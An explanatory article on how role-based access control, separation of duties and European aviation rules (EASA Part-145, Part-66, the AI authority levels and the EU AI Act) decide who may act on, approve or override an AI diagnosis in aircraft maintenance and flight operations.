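# Role-based authorisation and accountability in AI decision support for safety-critical operations

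## What it means to be authorised and to be accountable

Role-based authorisation ties what people may see, do and approve in a computer system to their jobs. The same principle applies in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, with or without software. Law or the organisation reserves many decisions for particular people, who must follow approved procedures and answer for the result. Approved procedures are instructions, manuals or data that a regulator or an authorised organisation has accepted for the task. Decision support is software that informs or recommends these reserved decisions, while a person still makes them. Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, reviewed the research on AI in these fields and found that its most common primary role was assisting decisions. When an AI system diagnoses a fault or suggests a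 treatment, the people around it therefore already have, or lack, the right to act on its output.

### One fault message, three readers

An airliner is at the gate, forty minutes before departure, when its monitoring system reports a fault in a valve that feeds air to the cabin. A decision-support tool adds that the valve is probably sound, that its sensor has failed, and that replacing the sensor should clear the fault. A gate agent, a mechanic and the captain all see the message. The gate agent can hold boarding and warn passengers of a delay, the mechanic can open the panel and change the sensor following the maintenance manual, and the captain can decline to take the aircraft in its current condition.

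None of them can declare the repair good on the basis of those jobs alone. In Europe, that is done by certifying staff, the maintenance personnel whom an approved organisation authorises to release an aircraft or component to service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes the rules and guidance for such organisations in *Annex II (Part-145)*. Under the guidance, mechanics should be able to carry out tasks to the standard in the maintenance data, and they report defects and mistakes to their supervisors. Certifying staff should be able to judge whether the work is ready for release.

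Seeing an output, acting on it and approving the action are three separate permissions. A tool that treats every logged-in employee alike merges them. Even permission to see an output needs some thought, because a gate agent who reads "the valve is probably sound" may tell the captain "maintenance says it's fine", leaving out the manual reference, the "probably" and the name of anyone responsible for the assessment. Hiding the fault altogether would be no better, because the gate agent can use the news of a delay. A sensible design might show the gate agent the expected delay and keep the diagnosis for people who can check it.

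### Identity, permission, power and duty

Authentication establishes that users are who they claim to be, as when the mechanic taps a badge and types a code. Authorisation is permission for an identified person or program to see, do or approve a specified thing. Once logged in, the mechanic can open the diagnosis and record the sensor change, but the system refuses a release signature from the same account.

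Authority is a recognised power, given by law or an organisation, to make decisions that bind others. When a certifying engineer releases an aircraft, for example, the airline may fly it. Software permissions can reflect this authority but cannot grant it. A mechanic who borrows the engineer's password gains the software's permission to release the aircraft, but not the authority to do so. An engineer whose account is locked by mistake still has that authority, even though they can't use it in the usual way.

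Being skilled at a task does not give a person the authority to do it. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, give the example of Jane Doe, who may be competent to head several departments but is assigned to head only one. An AI tool would confuse competence with authority if it inferred from a mechanic's excellent questions that he could be trusted with the release.

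Responsibility here means the duty to carry out a task. The mechanic has to change the sensor properly and report anything that looks wrong. Accountability is the duty to answer for a decision or its outcome, including to a regulator or court. If the valve sticks during the climb, the engineer who signed the release must explain why the aircraft seemed fit to fly, even if someone else did the work.

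Problems arise when an organisation assigns someone a duty without the power to carry it out. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a template for documenting who oversees an AI system, with separate entries for a person's authority (the power to make decisions independently) and responsibilities (the duties assigned to that person). They warn that a badly designed arrangement can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of human control. In the hangar, an example would be a supervisor whose job description includes "monitor the tool's diagnoses" but whose account does not let them reject one. The paper presents a framework and tries it out on four domains, including air traffic control and medical diagnostics. It does not measure how often such arrangements fail, but it gives organisations a way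 to find them before an accident happens.

### How role-based access control works

Software usually determines what a person may do through role-based access control, in which permissions belong to roles and people obtain them by holding a role. A role is a job function, such as dispatcher or certifying engineer. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) set out an early formal version in *Role-Based Access Controls* at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They argued against discretionary access control, in which a user who can open a file may let others open it too. That makes sense if users own their files, but in a hospital or a bank they mostly don't. A doctor may prescribe medicine, for example, but should not be able to pass that power on to a nurse.

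Ferraiolo and Kuhn assigned each role a set of transactions, where a transaction is a program together with the data it may access. Their banking example shows why "read" and "write" permissions alone are too crude. A teller entering a deposit and an accounting supervisor making a correction may need exactly the same access to the same files, but they run different processes and different entries go into the log. The same holds in maintenance, where recording a repair and releasing an aircraft might each add one line to the same record.

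Three rules govern every transaction after login. The user must have an active role, the user must be authorised for that role, and the role must be authorised for the transaction.

Sandhu and colleagues restated the scheme with four components: users, roles, permissions and sessions. One list, which they call *UA*, assigns users to roles. Another, *PA*, assigns permissions to roles. A session begins when a user logs in and switches on some or all of the roles that *UA* allows. For a session *s*, the available permissions are everything that the active roles carry between them:

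$$\text{permissions}(s)=\bigcup_{r\,\in\,\text{roles}(s)}\{\,p : (p,r)\in PA\,\}$$

A request passes only if the permission it needs is in that set. Here is a small maintenance system with three users (Ana, Ben and Chloe), three roles and four permissions. It doesn't include the captain because the captain accepts or refuses the aircraft outside the system.

| Role | Held by | Read fault message | Read AI diagnosis | Record repair | Release aircraft |
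|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate agent | Ana | yes | no | no | no |
| Mechanic | Ben, Chloe | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Certifying engineer | Chloe | yes | yes | no | yes |

Ana asks for the AI diagnosis, but the system refuses because her only role permits her to read the fault message and nothing else. Ben reads the diagnosis, replaces the sensor and records the repair, all of which his role as mechanic allows. When he then tries to release the aircraft, the system refuses because no role he can activate includes that permission.

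Chloe, a certifying engineer, logs in with only her mechanic role active and tries to release the aircraft. The system refuses her as well, because it checks only the roles active in the session. When she activates her certifying role, the request passes. Sandhu and colleagues justify this rule on the grounds that a person with a powerful role can keep it switched off during ordinary work, so that a slip or a stray command does less damage.

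According to NIST, American standards bodies adopted a version of the role-based model as an industry standard, INCITS 359, in 2004. The model is routine in business software. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) still described its use in language models, the AI systems that generate text in answer to questions, as largely unexplored.

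### Separation of duties

With both roles active, Chloe has all four permissions, so she can record a repair and release the aircraft without anyone else's approval. The table does not enforce separation of duties, the rule that no single person may both carry out and approve a critical act.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn describe two ways to stop people from approving their own work, using the example of one employee who starts a payment and another who authorises it. A static rule forbids anyone to hold both roles. The organisation can check compliance by reading the list of role assignments, but Chloe would have to give up one of her roles, which could ground aircraft on a night shift with two engineers. A dynamic rule lets her hold both roles and blocks her only from approving her own work. Ferraiolo and Kuhn point out that this requires the system to check the user's identity as well as the role.

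Sandhu and colleagues also mention an option that lets a person hold two roles but never have both active at once. That would do little in the hangar, because Chloe could record the repair as a mechanic, switch roles and release the aircraft ten minutes later. The release check depends on a record of who did each step, and Sandhu and colleagues place the control of such sequences outside role-based access control, so designers have to build it on top. They also need to make sure that each person has exactly one user identifier. If Chloe has two accounts, she can approve her own repair and the software will register two people.

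Aviation does not require a second person for every job, however. EASA guidance provides for maintenance organisations with a single employee, who does the maintenance and is the only one who may release it. These organisations are limited to work such as light aircraft and components. An outside auditor can provide independence by checking the organisation's compliance, with at least two visits a year, one of them unannounced. In larger organisations, the manager who monitors compliance should not be one of the people responsible for running maintenance. Someone must judge how much separation each task needs, and role-based access control can then enforce that judgement, whether it is sound or not.

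### Why a job title is too coarse

Chloe's role as a certifying engineer only partly determines whether she may release the aircraft. Her licence may have expired. It may also be for a different aircraft type, or cover mechanical work but not avionics. Under EASA's guidance, organisations should assess each individual and use that person's qualifications to decide which tasks he or she may perform, supervise or sign off.

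Authorisation can depend on other conditions as well as a role. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's third rule left room for this in 1992: a user can execute a transaction *only if* the active role allows it. The role is necessary, but other conditions may also apply. Their example is a trainee who holds the role of Supervisor with access to just some of a supervisor's transactions. This approach is better than creating a separate role for each combination of conditions. An airline with eight aircraft types and three categories of licence would need twenty-four versions of "certifying engineer", and those roles still would not account for expiry dates.

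For Chloe, the software would first check her role, then check whether her licence is in date and covers this aircraft, and whether the organisation has authorised her for this task. This information is usually kept in another database, such as the training department's. If that database is a week out of date, the software can apply every rule correctly and still let the wrong person sign.

People can also be authorised to do work that their job titles would not suggest. If an aircraft is away from any supported location, the maintenance organisation may issue the captain a limited authorisation to certify a specified task, provided it is satisfied that the captain has had enough practical training. If an aircraft is unexpectedly grounded where no suitable certifying staff are available, the organisation may grant a one-off authorisation to certain other experienced people. It must report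 this to the regulator within seven days and have an approved organisation re-check any work that could affect flight safety. A system that checked only job titles would refuse both the captain and the person with the one-off authorisation, and the people on the spot would probably find a way around it.

### The accountable manager

The engineer who signs for the sensor is accountable for that one release. Under European aviation rules, a named person, the accountable manager, must answer for whether the hangar had enough engineers that night, and whether they had the training to use the tool and the time to check its diagnosis.

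The accountable manager is an executive with the corporate authority to ensure that the organisation can pay for its maintenance and carry it out in line with the rules. The manager must make the necessary resources available, establish and promote the safety policy, and show a basic understanding of the regulation. In its guidance, EASA normally expects the chief executive to hold the post, and it does not require the manager to have technical knowledge, because the organisation's own approved manual defines the maintenance standards. The UK CAA's *CAMO.A.305 Personnel requirements* sets out the same post, in nearly the same words, for organisations that manage an aircraft's continuing airworthiness (its fitness to fly over its working life).

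The accountable manager could not diagnose the valve, but answers for the organisation that repairs it because he or she controls what the engineer can't, chiefly money and staffing. The accountable manager also nominates the people responsible for maintenance, compliance monitoring and safety management, who must have direct access to him or her. Under the guidance, if available working hours in any one function fall more than 25% short of plan over a calendar month, the shortfall should be reported to the accountable manager for review. A chief executive who cut the hangar's staff because the AI tool had made diagnosis faster would find it hard to argue afterwards that only the engineer who signed was accountable.

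In the software, by contrast, this executive may need very few permissions. The job does not require an account that can release an aircraft, and giving the chief executive one out of deference to rank would be a mistake.

### Five questions for any case

The same five questions apply to an accident, a rulebook or a software outage.

Developers often don't know in advance who their users will be because, as Bach and colleagues note, they tend to build a system for one task and hope that it will serve a broad range of people. The user may not be human. Sandhu and colleagues allowed in 1996 that the term could extend to autonomous agents, and today a person may delegate a limited part of their permissions to a program.

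Authorisation defines what a user may do. It must treat viewing, acting and approving as separate permissions, and each permission must apply to the specific aircraft or patient at that moment.

Refusing Ben's release request is only useful if the request then reaches Chloe, or someone else with the authority to decide, in time. Passing a decision to such a person is called escalation. Strict permissions without working escalation encourage people to share passwords.

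Authorisation covers which procedure a person may follow. Under EASA's guidance, maintenance planners, who turn requirements into tasks, should understand that they have no authority to deviate from the maintenance data. An AI recommendation does not give them that authority. Even if the tool finds a quicker repair that would work, nobody in the hangar may use it until someone with the power to approve it has done so.

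Naming more overseers does not always improve accountability. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers, they found a risk of diffused responsibility, in which each person can assume that the other is checking.

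## European aviation rules on how much authority an AI system may have

EASA classifies AI systems by how much of the work of choosing and carrying out actions people hand over to them. The tool in the hangar suggests a repair, and a mechanic decides whether to carry it out. Other systems could choose an action and perform it themselves, with or without a person watching. Concept Paper Issue 2 (2024), EASA's guidance for companies seeking approval of machine-learning systems, sets out most of the scheme. The guidance is not binding law, but EASA already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, the extra requirements a regulator sets when existing standards do not cover a product's novel features.

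### Levels 0 to 3B

A system's level depends mainly on who makes the decision, who carries out the action and who can override it. Issue 2 has three main levels, and EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 below them in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific. The examples in this table are only illustrations, because a real system's level depends on the details of its design.

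| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Who can override | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | No decision follows directly from the output | The system only gathers and analyses data | Nothing to override | Software that sorts engine sensor data overnight |
| 1A: human augmentation | The user | The user | The user can ignore the output | A camera system that highlights possible debris on a runway |
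| 1B: help with choosing | The user, with advice | The user | The user can reject the advice | The hangar tool that blames the valve's sensor |
| 2A: cooperation | The user, or the system under the user's direction | The system can act automatically | The user, at any time | Automatic taxiing along a route the crew has entered |
| 2B: collaboration | As in 2A, but towards a shared goal | The user or the system | The user, at any time | A cockpit assistant that plans a diversion with the pilot and retunes the radios |
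| 3A: supervised advanced automation | The system | The system | A person at a distance | A cargo drone that reroutes itself while a supervisor on the ground waits for alerts |
| 3B: unsupervised advanced automation | The system | The system | No user | A drone that inspects runway lights with nobody supervising |

Levels 0 and 1 differ in whether a user deals with the AI directly, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's next concept paper. People make all the decisions at both levels.

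Levels 1 and 2 differ in who can put a decision into effect. If an update let the hangar tool reset the valve's controller as well as diagnose the fault, the tool would move to Level 2 because it could now act on its diagnoses, even if they were no better than before.

AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, a system made by Kairós Aeroespacial that seems to stay at Level 1B. It helps flight crews organise information, compare options and notice uncertainty. Kairós describes the pilot as the decision-maker and says the software should let the crew trace its reasoning.

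At Level 2A, the system helps users reach their own goals. At Level 2B, the user and the system pursue a shared goal, maintain a shared understanding of the situation and communicate about it. Permissions for Level 2B are harder to write in advance because the division of work can change during a flight. For example, allowing the cockpit assistant to retune the radios while the captain is busy requires a definition of "busy".

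The levels measure authority and give little indication of danger, for which EASA uses separate assurance levels. For equipment on aircraft, these run downwards from A, the most demanding. Under Issue 2, EASA will at first accept systems trained on labelled examples only if their AI components do not need level A or B. For systems that find patterns in unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. A tool that only advises a pilot could therefore be ruled out because a wrong answer might be catastrophic, while a less critical system could be allowed to act by itself under supervision.

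It is unclear when the higher levels will matter in practice. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the proposed rules, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, and expects to approve the first Level 3B systems in 2050. This is one trainer's account, however, and EASA has been writing guidance for Level 2 applicants since 2024.

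### Who answers at each level

In Issue 2, EASA considers accountability at Levels 1 and 2 "unaffected compared to current practices". At Level 2 the system has partial authority, but the user keeps full oversight and remains accountable for the operation. At Level 3 the system has full authority to make and implement decisions, and EASA says future guidance will have to consider how this transfer affects accountability.

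The claim is easy to accept for Level 1, because the mechanic still decides whether to act on the system's diagnosis, and the certifying engineer and the accountable manager keep their existing duties.

Level 2 needs more justification. The obvious comparison is with the autopilot. It moves the controls without the captain approving each movement, but the captain remains accountable for the flight and can disconnect it. If that arrangement works for an autopilot, it could work for a taxiing system.

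But the comparison depends on whether the captain can use the override in time. If the taxiing system fails to recognise the line where the aircraft must stop before a runway, the crew may have two or three seconds to notice and brake. If the display shows the system's planned stopping point, they have a fair chance of braking in time. If it shows only "taxi mode active", the captain is just as accountable but has much less control. This is the illusion of control that Gaube and colleagues warn about.

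In its 2026 paper, EASA says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks for a workable human role that includes training, alerting, override and recovery. So "unaffected" identifies who will have to answer after an accident, but whether it is fair to hold that person to account depends on the design of the particular system. EASA offers the claim as a starting point for its guidance and does not test whether users can exercise the control it assumes.

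EASA addressed Level 3 in Proposed Issue 3, which it published on 3 June 2026 and opened for comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the draft completes the technical scope of its AI roadmap by adding advanced automation and techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. With advanced automation, the user may be somewhere else or not present at all.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring in place of a person.

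Under remote oversight, a supervisor can still be held accountable, but depends on the system's alert. If the cargo drone goes off course without detecting it, the supervisor's screen looks normal, and it would be harsh to blame the supervisor for not responding.

When oversight is delegated to an automated monitor, the monitor may well react faster than a person could, but it cannot be held legally accountable. If it fails to stop the drone, the manufacturer, the operator or the regulator that approved it might have to explain why it seemed good enough, and they would probably disagree about which of them is responsible. Someone must therefore still be named as accountable before the flight.

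In September 2026, three months after the draft appeared, EASA still listed "Who remains responsible for the decision or action" under advanced automation as a question for regulators to raise with applicants. EASA may have done so partly because it expects the answer to differ between systems. The paper gives no default answer, so applicants need to bring their own.

Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong raises the same problem for air taxis in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026). An air taxi may be able to calculate a new route in mid-air, but it also needs permission to choose one. Yi argues that the machine needs both certification and rules that define the authority under which it operates.

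### The proposed rules on human oversight

On 10 November 2025, EASA began to turn this guidance into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for public comment. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the notice prepares the industry for requirements on Levels 1 and 2. It covers AI assurance (evidence that the system does its job reliably), human factors and ethics.

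EASA told Halldale that the proposal classifies systems by their level of authority and uses safety impact as an additional criterion for adjusting the assurance requirements. Operators should be able to understand a system's limitations and intervene safely. For this, EASA relies on explanations that people can use during operations and on design that starts from the human's task.

According to Issue 2, such explanations should be understandable, reliable and relevant, with the right amount of detail at the right time. For example, an accident investigator may need to know how the model weighed each sensor reading, while a captain deciding whether to brake needs to know where the aircraft will stop. The human-factors guidance also covers how users and systems work together, the interface between them, and the handling of errors and failures.

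EASA's proposal would also affect accountability by barring a certified system from continuing to learn while in operation. Developers would have to retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change. Otherwise the system could change after an engineer approved it, and it would be hard to say who had approved the version in use.

Organisations would also have to keep traceable records to support oversight and investigations. If the tool calculated that the valve was suspect but the mechanic's screen showed only "replace sensor", the mechanic should not have to answer for the missing warning. The records should therefore include what appeared on the screen and when, as well as the system's output.

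The comment period on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to comments. The proposal shows what EASA intends to require, but its wording could change until the process is finished.

A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual aviation domains. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned it for 2026. EASA's list of affected regulations includes those on aircrew, air traffic controller licensing, air traffic management, aerodromes and information security.

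The second proposal may matter more for authorisation than the first, which describes what makes an AI system trustworthy regardless of who uses it. The domain rules set out who may fly, control traffic or sign for maintenance under European law, so they are the natural place to specify who may accept an AI system's output and who may switch the system off.

### When an AI tool needs qualification

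Maintenance companies, manufacturers and other approved organisations use many AI tools in their own work, outside the cockpit. EASA's 2026 paper proposes a test for when such a tool needs qualification, meaning formal evidence that it is dependable enough for its purpose. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If they rely on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

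Suppose the hangar tool diagnoses a faulty sensor. If the mechanic measures the sensor with a separate instrument and tests the valve as the manual requires, the tool has saved time by suggesting where to look first, and EASA's test may not require the tool to be qualified. On a busier night, the mechanic might replace the sensor because of the diagnosis, see the fault message disappear, and leave the valve untested. The hangar has then relied on the tool to rule out a faulty valve, so the tool should be qualified.

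Users can easily end up verifying what a tool flags but not what it clears. Issue 2 includes a use case on detecting damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images. When such a tool marks a possible crack, an inspector will probably look at it. When it marks nothing, the inspector may go on to the next image and miss any crack the tool missed. Full verification would require someone to examine the cleared images too, which could use up most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

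An inspector who sees the tool's result before looking at the image may be influenced by it, and so may not be checking "independently". Medical researchers have tested how often reviewers in that position catch errors. Having the inspector record a finding before seeing the tool's result would make the check more independent, though slower.

Whether a tool needs qualification can therefore change even if the software stays the same. Hangar staff might check every diagnosis in January but only one in five by June, because the tool has a good reputation and the night shift is short-staffed. Each skipped check seems reasonable at the time. The staff would notice the change only if they recorded who verified each output and how.

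EASA presents the test as a principle for aviation rules to follow, with a risk-based filter for each domain. It says only that verified tools "may not" require qualification. A maintenance company could use the test to plan its checks, but it could not treat the paper as an exemption.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, divides the work of human oversight between the provider that develops a high-risk system and the deployer that uses it.

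Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when other evidence shows it is wrong.

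These duties leave room for judgement. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, notes that providers must do two things only "where appropriate": build in constraints that the system cannot override, and include mechanisms that guide an overseer on whether, when and how to intervene.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A hangar supervisor whose account cannot reject a diagnosis would lack the necessary authority, however well trained.

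Neither article directly binds the maker of a certified aviation product. Article 2 applies only a few of the Act's provisions to products covered by certain sectoral laws, including the EU's basic aviation regulation. One is Article 108, which amends the aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. Article 14 is in that section, and EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as a response to it.

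Article 26 is in Section 3, so Article 108 does not bring it into aviation law. The requirement that overseers have authority must come from aviation's own rules on licences, qualifications and approvals. Those rules are detailed, at least in maintenance, but rules on who may release an aircraft do not determine who may reject an AI diagnosis.

The indirect route also gives aviation regulators some freedom over Article 14, because they only have to take its requirements into account, not comply with them. The article calls for oversight by natural persons, but in a delegated oversight system the overseer is software. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA designed both remote and delegated oversight to satisfy Article 14. Delegated oversight seems to do so only if the people who design, approve and monitor the oversight system count as the human overseers, even if none of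 them is watching the flight. A company directly subject to Article 14 might find that harder to argue.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and workforce management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. For certified aviation products, the start date of the oversight duties will depend on when aviation rules containing them take effect.

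Airlines may still come under the Act directly as employers. Annex III covers software that allocates work based on people's behaviour or personal traits, so Article 26 could apply from December 2027 to an airline that used such software to assign crew to flights. The person overseeing the crew roster would then have a clearer right under the Act to the authority they need than a pilot overseeing a certified cockpit assistant.

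### Full human control or graded authority

Pilots' associations object to giving AI systems any operational authority, including the partial authority of Level 2. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) set out their conditions for using AI in a joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. An AI system should offer options, never a fixed outcome, and should show how it selected them and its confidence level for each. The pilot should choose an option, or none, and start any action. The pilot must also be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output.

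ECA and IFALPA mainly argue that control should match accountability. As long as pilots, controllers and maintenance staff answer for the outcome of an AI-assisted decision, they need enough understanding and authority to control it. If a system shares the decision, it may become unclear where the pilot's liability ends. ECA and IFALPA expect people to protect themselves as a result. A pilot might follow a poor recommendation because departing from it would be harder to defend at an inquiry. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk and reports no cases.

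In comments to Halldale, ECA warned against rules that could be read as giving AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings at the technology's current maturity. Level 1 largely fits the associations' conditions, but Level 2 does not, because the system can select and start an action before the pilot agrees to it.

EASA argues for graded authority because AI systems vary widely. A program that suggests a radio frequency, for example, does not need the same safeguards as one that steers an aircraft. EASA says grading lets it allow low-risk applications to advance more quickly and keep the strongest oversight for the most critical ones. It also maintains that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not. If that is true of a particular system, refusing to let it act means losing that safety improvement.

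EASA's case is stronger when time is short. A crew with twenty minutes to pick a diversion airport can reasonably choose from a list of options. Offering a list is much less reasonable when an aircraft is about to roll across a runway, and an automatic stop that the pilot can override might be safer. The pilots' associations could reply that conventional automation can already apply the brakes, and that engineers can trace why it did so.

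That reply points to a disagreement about how much of a system people must understand before they rely on it. ECA and IFALPA consider "black box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can trace, unsuitable for safety-critical aviation. EASA also wants explanations, but it accepts in Issue 2 that developers may not always be able to explain a system fully, in which case it would manage the remaining risk by other means. A member of either association who accepted automatic braking in principle could still reject a braking system whose reasoning could not be fully explained.

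The associations' request for equal treatment is also in tension with a rule that an AI system may only ever offer options. They ask regulators to certify AI to the same standard as any other aircraft system and to give it no more authority than a normal one, but some normal systems, such as the autopilot, already act without the pilot approving each movement. The associations would need to show that learned behaviour is different enough to justify the stricter rule. Their best evidence is probably their point that an AI system may give a made-up answer outside the conditions it was designed for without warning the user.

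The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also keeps responsibility with people. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), it asks the industry to avoid personifying AI and to treat it as a tool. The roadmap distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. EASA makes a similar distinction when it excludes learning during operations. EASA's language of "teaming" and "collaboration" is harder to reconcile with the FAA's advice, because a word like "teammate" can suggest that the software is partly responsible.

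*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an EASA survey in which aviation professionals rated eight hypothetical uses of AI for comfort, trust and acceptance. Their opinions were generally uncertain, but they strongly favoured regulation in all eight cases and wanted EASA to lead in overseeing it.

Two thirds of respondents rejected at least one of the eight cases. This figure may make respondents seem more opposed than they were, because it includes anyone who accepted seven cases and rejected one. From this figure alone, the average rejection rate per case could be anywhere from about 8%, if each of these respondents rejected a single case, to 67%, if they all rejected every case.

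Respondents' reasons for refusing included concerns about harm to users, among them accountability, data protection and threats to their professions. Respondents separately raised the need for human oversight and control. The survey shows that professionals worry about who will answer for an AI-assisted decision, but it does not show whether the user would have enough control at Level 2. EASA would need trials with crews and working systems to establish that.

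## Aircraft maintenance: who may act on an AI diagnosis and release the aircraft

The hangar tool that diagnoses a faulty valve sensor only gives advice. People make every decision that follows, and European maintenance law divides those decisions among them. Mechanics must work from current maintenance data, and an engineer must sign a release certificate before the aircraft flies. The engineer needs a licence from a national authority and an authorisation from the maintenance organisation. The airline must manage the aircraft's continuing airworthiness, usually through a department with its own approval. All of these requirements apply even if the diagnosis is correct.

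| Link in the chain | What it permits | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Part-66 licence | Eligibility to certify certain kinds of work on certain aircraft | It expires, or covers the wrong category or aircraft type |
| The organisation's authorisation | Signing releases on the organisation's behalf, within stated limits | The licence lapses, or the holder lacks recent experience or training |
| Current maintenance data | Doing the task in a particular way | The revision is old, or the instruction comes from someone with no right to issue it |
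| Release certificate | Returning the aircraft to service after the work ordered | Staff did the work incorrectly, or know of a fault that endangers the flight |
| Continuing-airworthiness management | Flying the aircraft | Maintenance is overdue, or a defect needs repair before flight |

### Licences and the limit on troubleshooting

Part-66 of the EU's maintenance regulation deals with engineers' licences. B1 engineers can certify work on an airliner's structure, engines, and mechanical and electrical systems, while B2 engineers cover avionics. Category C engineers can release a large aircraft after base maintenance, the heavier work usually done in a hangar. Categories B3 and L serve light aircraft, and B2L is a restricted avionics licence.

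Under EASA guidance, troubleshooting and replacing components can count as line maintenance, which staff carry out while the aircraft stays in operation. A B1 or B2 engineer could therefore release the aircraft at the gate after the sensor change. If the same job formed part of a base check, B1 and B2 support staff would confirm that each task met the required standard, and a category C engineer would then sign for the whole check.

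Category A licence holders may release only minor scheduled work, up to about a weekly check, and simple repairs for which they have completed training on the aircraft type. In the December 2022 edition of the rules, EASA lists typical tasks such as changing wheels, brake units, cabin seats and wiper blades. National authorities can accept other simple tasks, but none should require troubleshooting.

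An AI diagnosis does not appear to remove that limit, because somebody still has to judge whether the diagnosis is right, and that judgement is a large part of troubleshooting. Suppose the only certifying person at a small airport one night holds a category A licence, and the authority has accepted this sensor change as a simple task. The airline might argue that no troubleshooting remains because the tool has already named the sensor. The guidance, worded in 2019, does not address software that proposes causes, but the airline's argument still looks weak. If the tool is wrong, a category A mechanic may lack the training to notice and has no authority to investigate further.

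The maintenance organisation doesn't have to station B1 and B2 engineers at every airport, but under the guidance its manual should include a procedure for defects that need them. For example, a B1 engineer might travel to the aircraft and use the tool's output to decide which test equipment and spare parts to bring. Using the tool this way would save time without changing who may release the aircraft.

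### The organisation's own authorisation

To sign for the airline's aircraft, Chloe needs a certification authorisation from her organisation as well as her licence. The authorisation states what she may release on the organisation's behalf. Under EASA guidance, the organisation's assessment of her competence should cover the aircraft type, the differences between models and configurations, and her attitude to safety and procedures. Some tasks, such as in-depth troubleshooting, may call for extra training and experience.

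To keep her authorisation, Chloe must hold a valid licence, have at least six months of relevant maintenance experience in any two-year period, and complete enough recurrent training in each two-year period to keep her knowledge up to date. This training should cover changes to aircraft and procedures, as well as cases in which staff did not follow a procedure and why. If the organisation introduced a diagnostic tool, the training could also cover cases in which staff relied on it too much.

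The people responsible for compliance monitoring are accountable for issuing these authorisations, although they may nominate others to issue them. A shift manager who needs the aircraft back by six in the morning cannot simply extend Chloe's authorisation to a type she does not know, and a good record with the diagnostic tool does not extend it either.

EASA's *Part-145* question-and-answer page explains that a subcontractor's employee can issue a release if the maintenance organisation has assessed and authorised that person. The release still carries the maintenance organisation's approval reference. A tool supplier's engineer with the right qualifications could therefore become certifying staff. Without that authorisation, the engineer can explain over the phone what the software found, but Chloe or a colleague must decide whether to release the aircraft.

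The sensor has a separate chain of approval. Staff who certify components in a workshop do not need a Part-66 licence, because the organisation qualifies them under its own procedures. They normally certify the work on an EASA Form 1, which does not give permission to install the part on a particular aircraft. Before fitting the sensor, Ben must check that its part number and modification status match the maintenance data for that aircraft. A tool that finds the sensor in the stores by matching only its name has not done this check.

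Ben may also be able to sign off the sensor change. A sign-off is a statement that someone has correctly performed one task or group of tasks, and the organisation can authorise people who are not certifying staff to give it. The release certificate comes later, and only certifying staff can issue it.

### What counts as maintenance data

Maintenance organisations must hold and use current maintenance data that applies to the aircraft. EASA's *Annex I (Part-M)*, the continuing airworthiness rules, defines this data. Some of it comes from regulators, for example as airworthiness directives, which require action on a known safety problem. Most of the rest comes from the design approval holder, such as the aircraft's manufacturer. Component makers' instructions qualify if they are acceptable to the design approval holder.

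The manufacturer's data typically includes the maintenance manual, wiring diagrams, parts catalogue and troubleshooting manual. The troubleshooting manual is approved data for diagnosing faults, which is also what the AI system does. For the valve message, the manual might require Ben to measure the sensor's resistance, inspect the wiring and then move the valve through its full range. There may be good grounds for the tool's diagnosis of a faulty sensor, perhaps because the same part failed on forty other aircraft. Ben can use that information to decide how urgently to order a spare, but it does not entitle him to skip the valve test.

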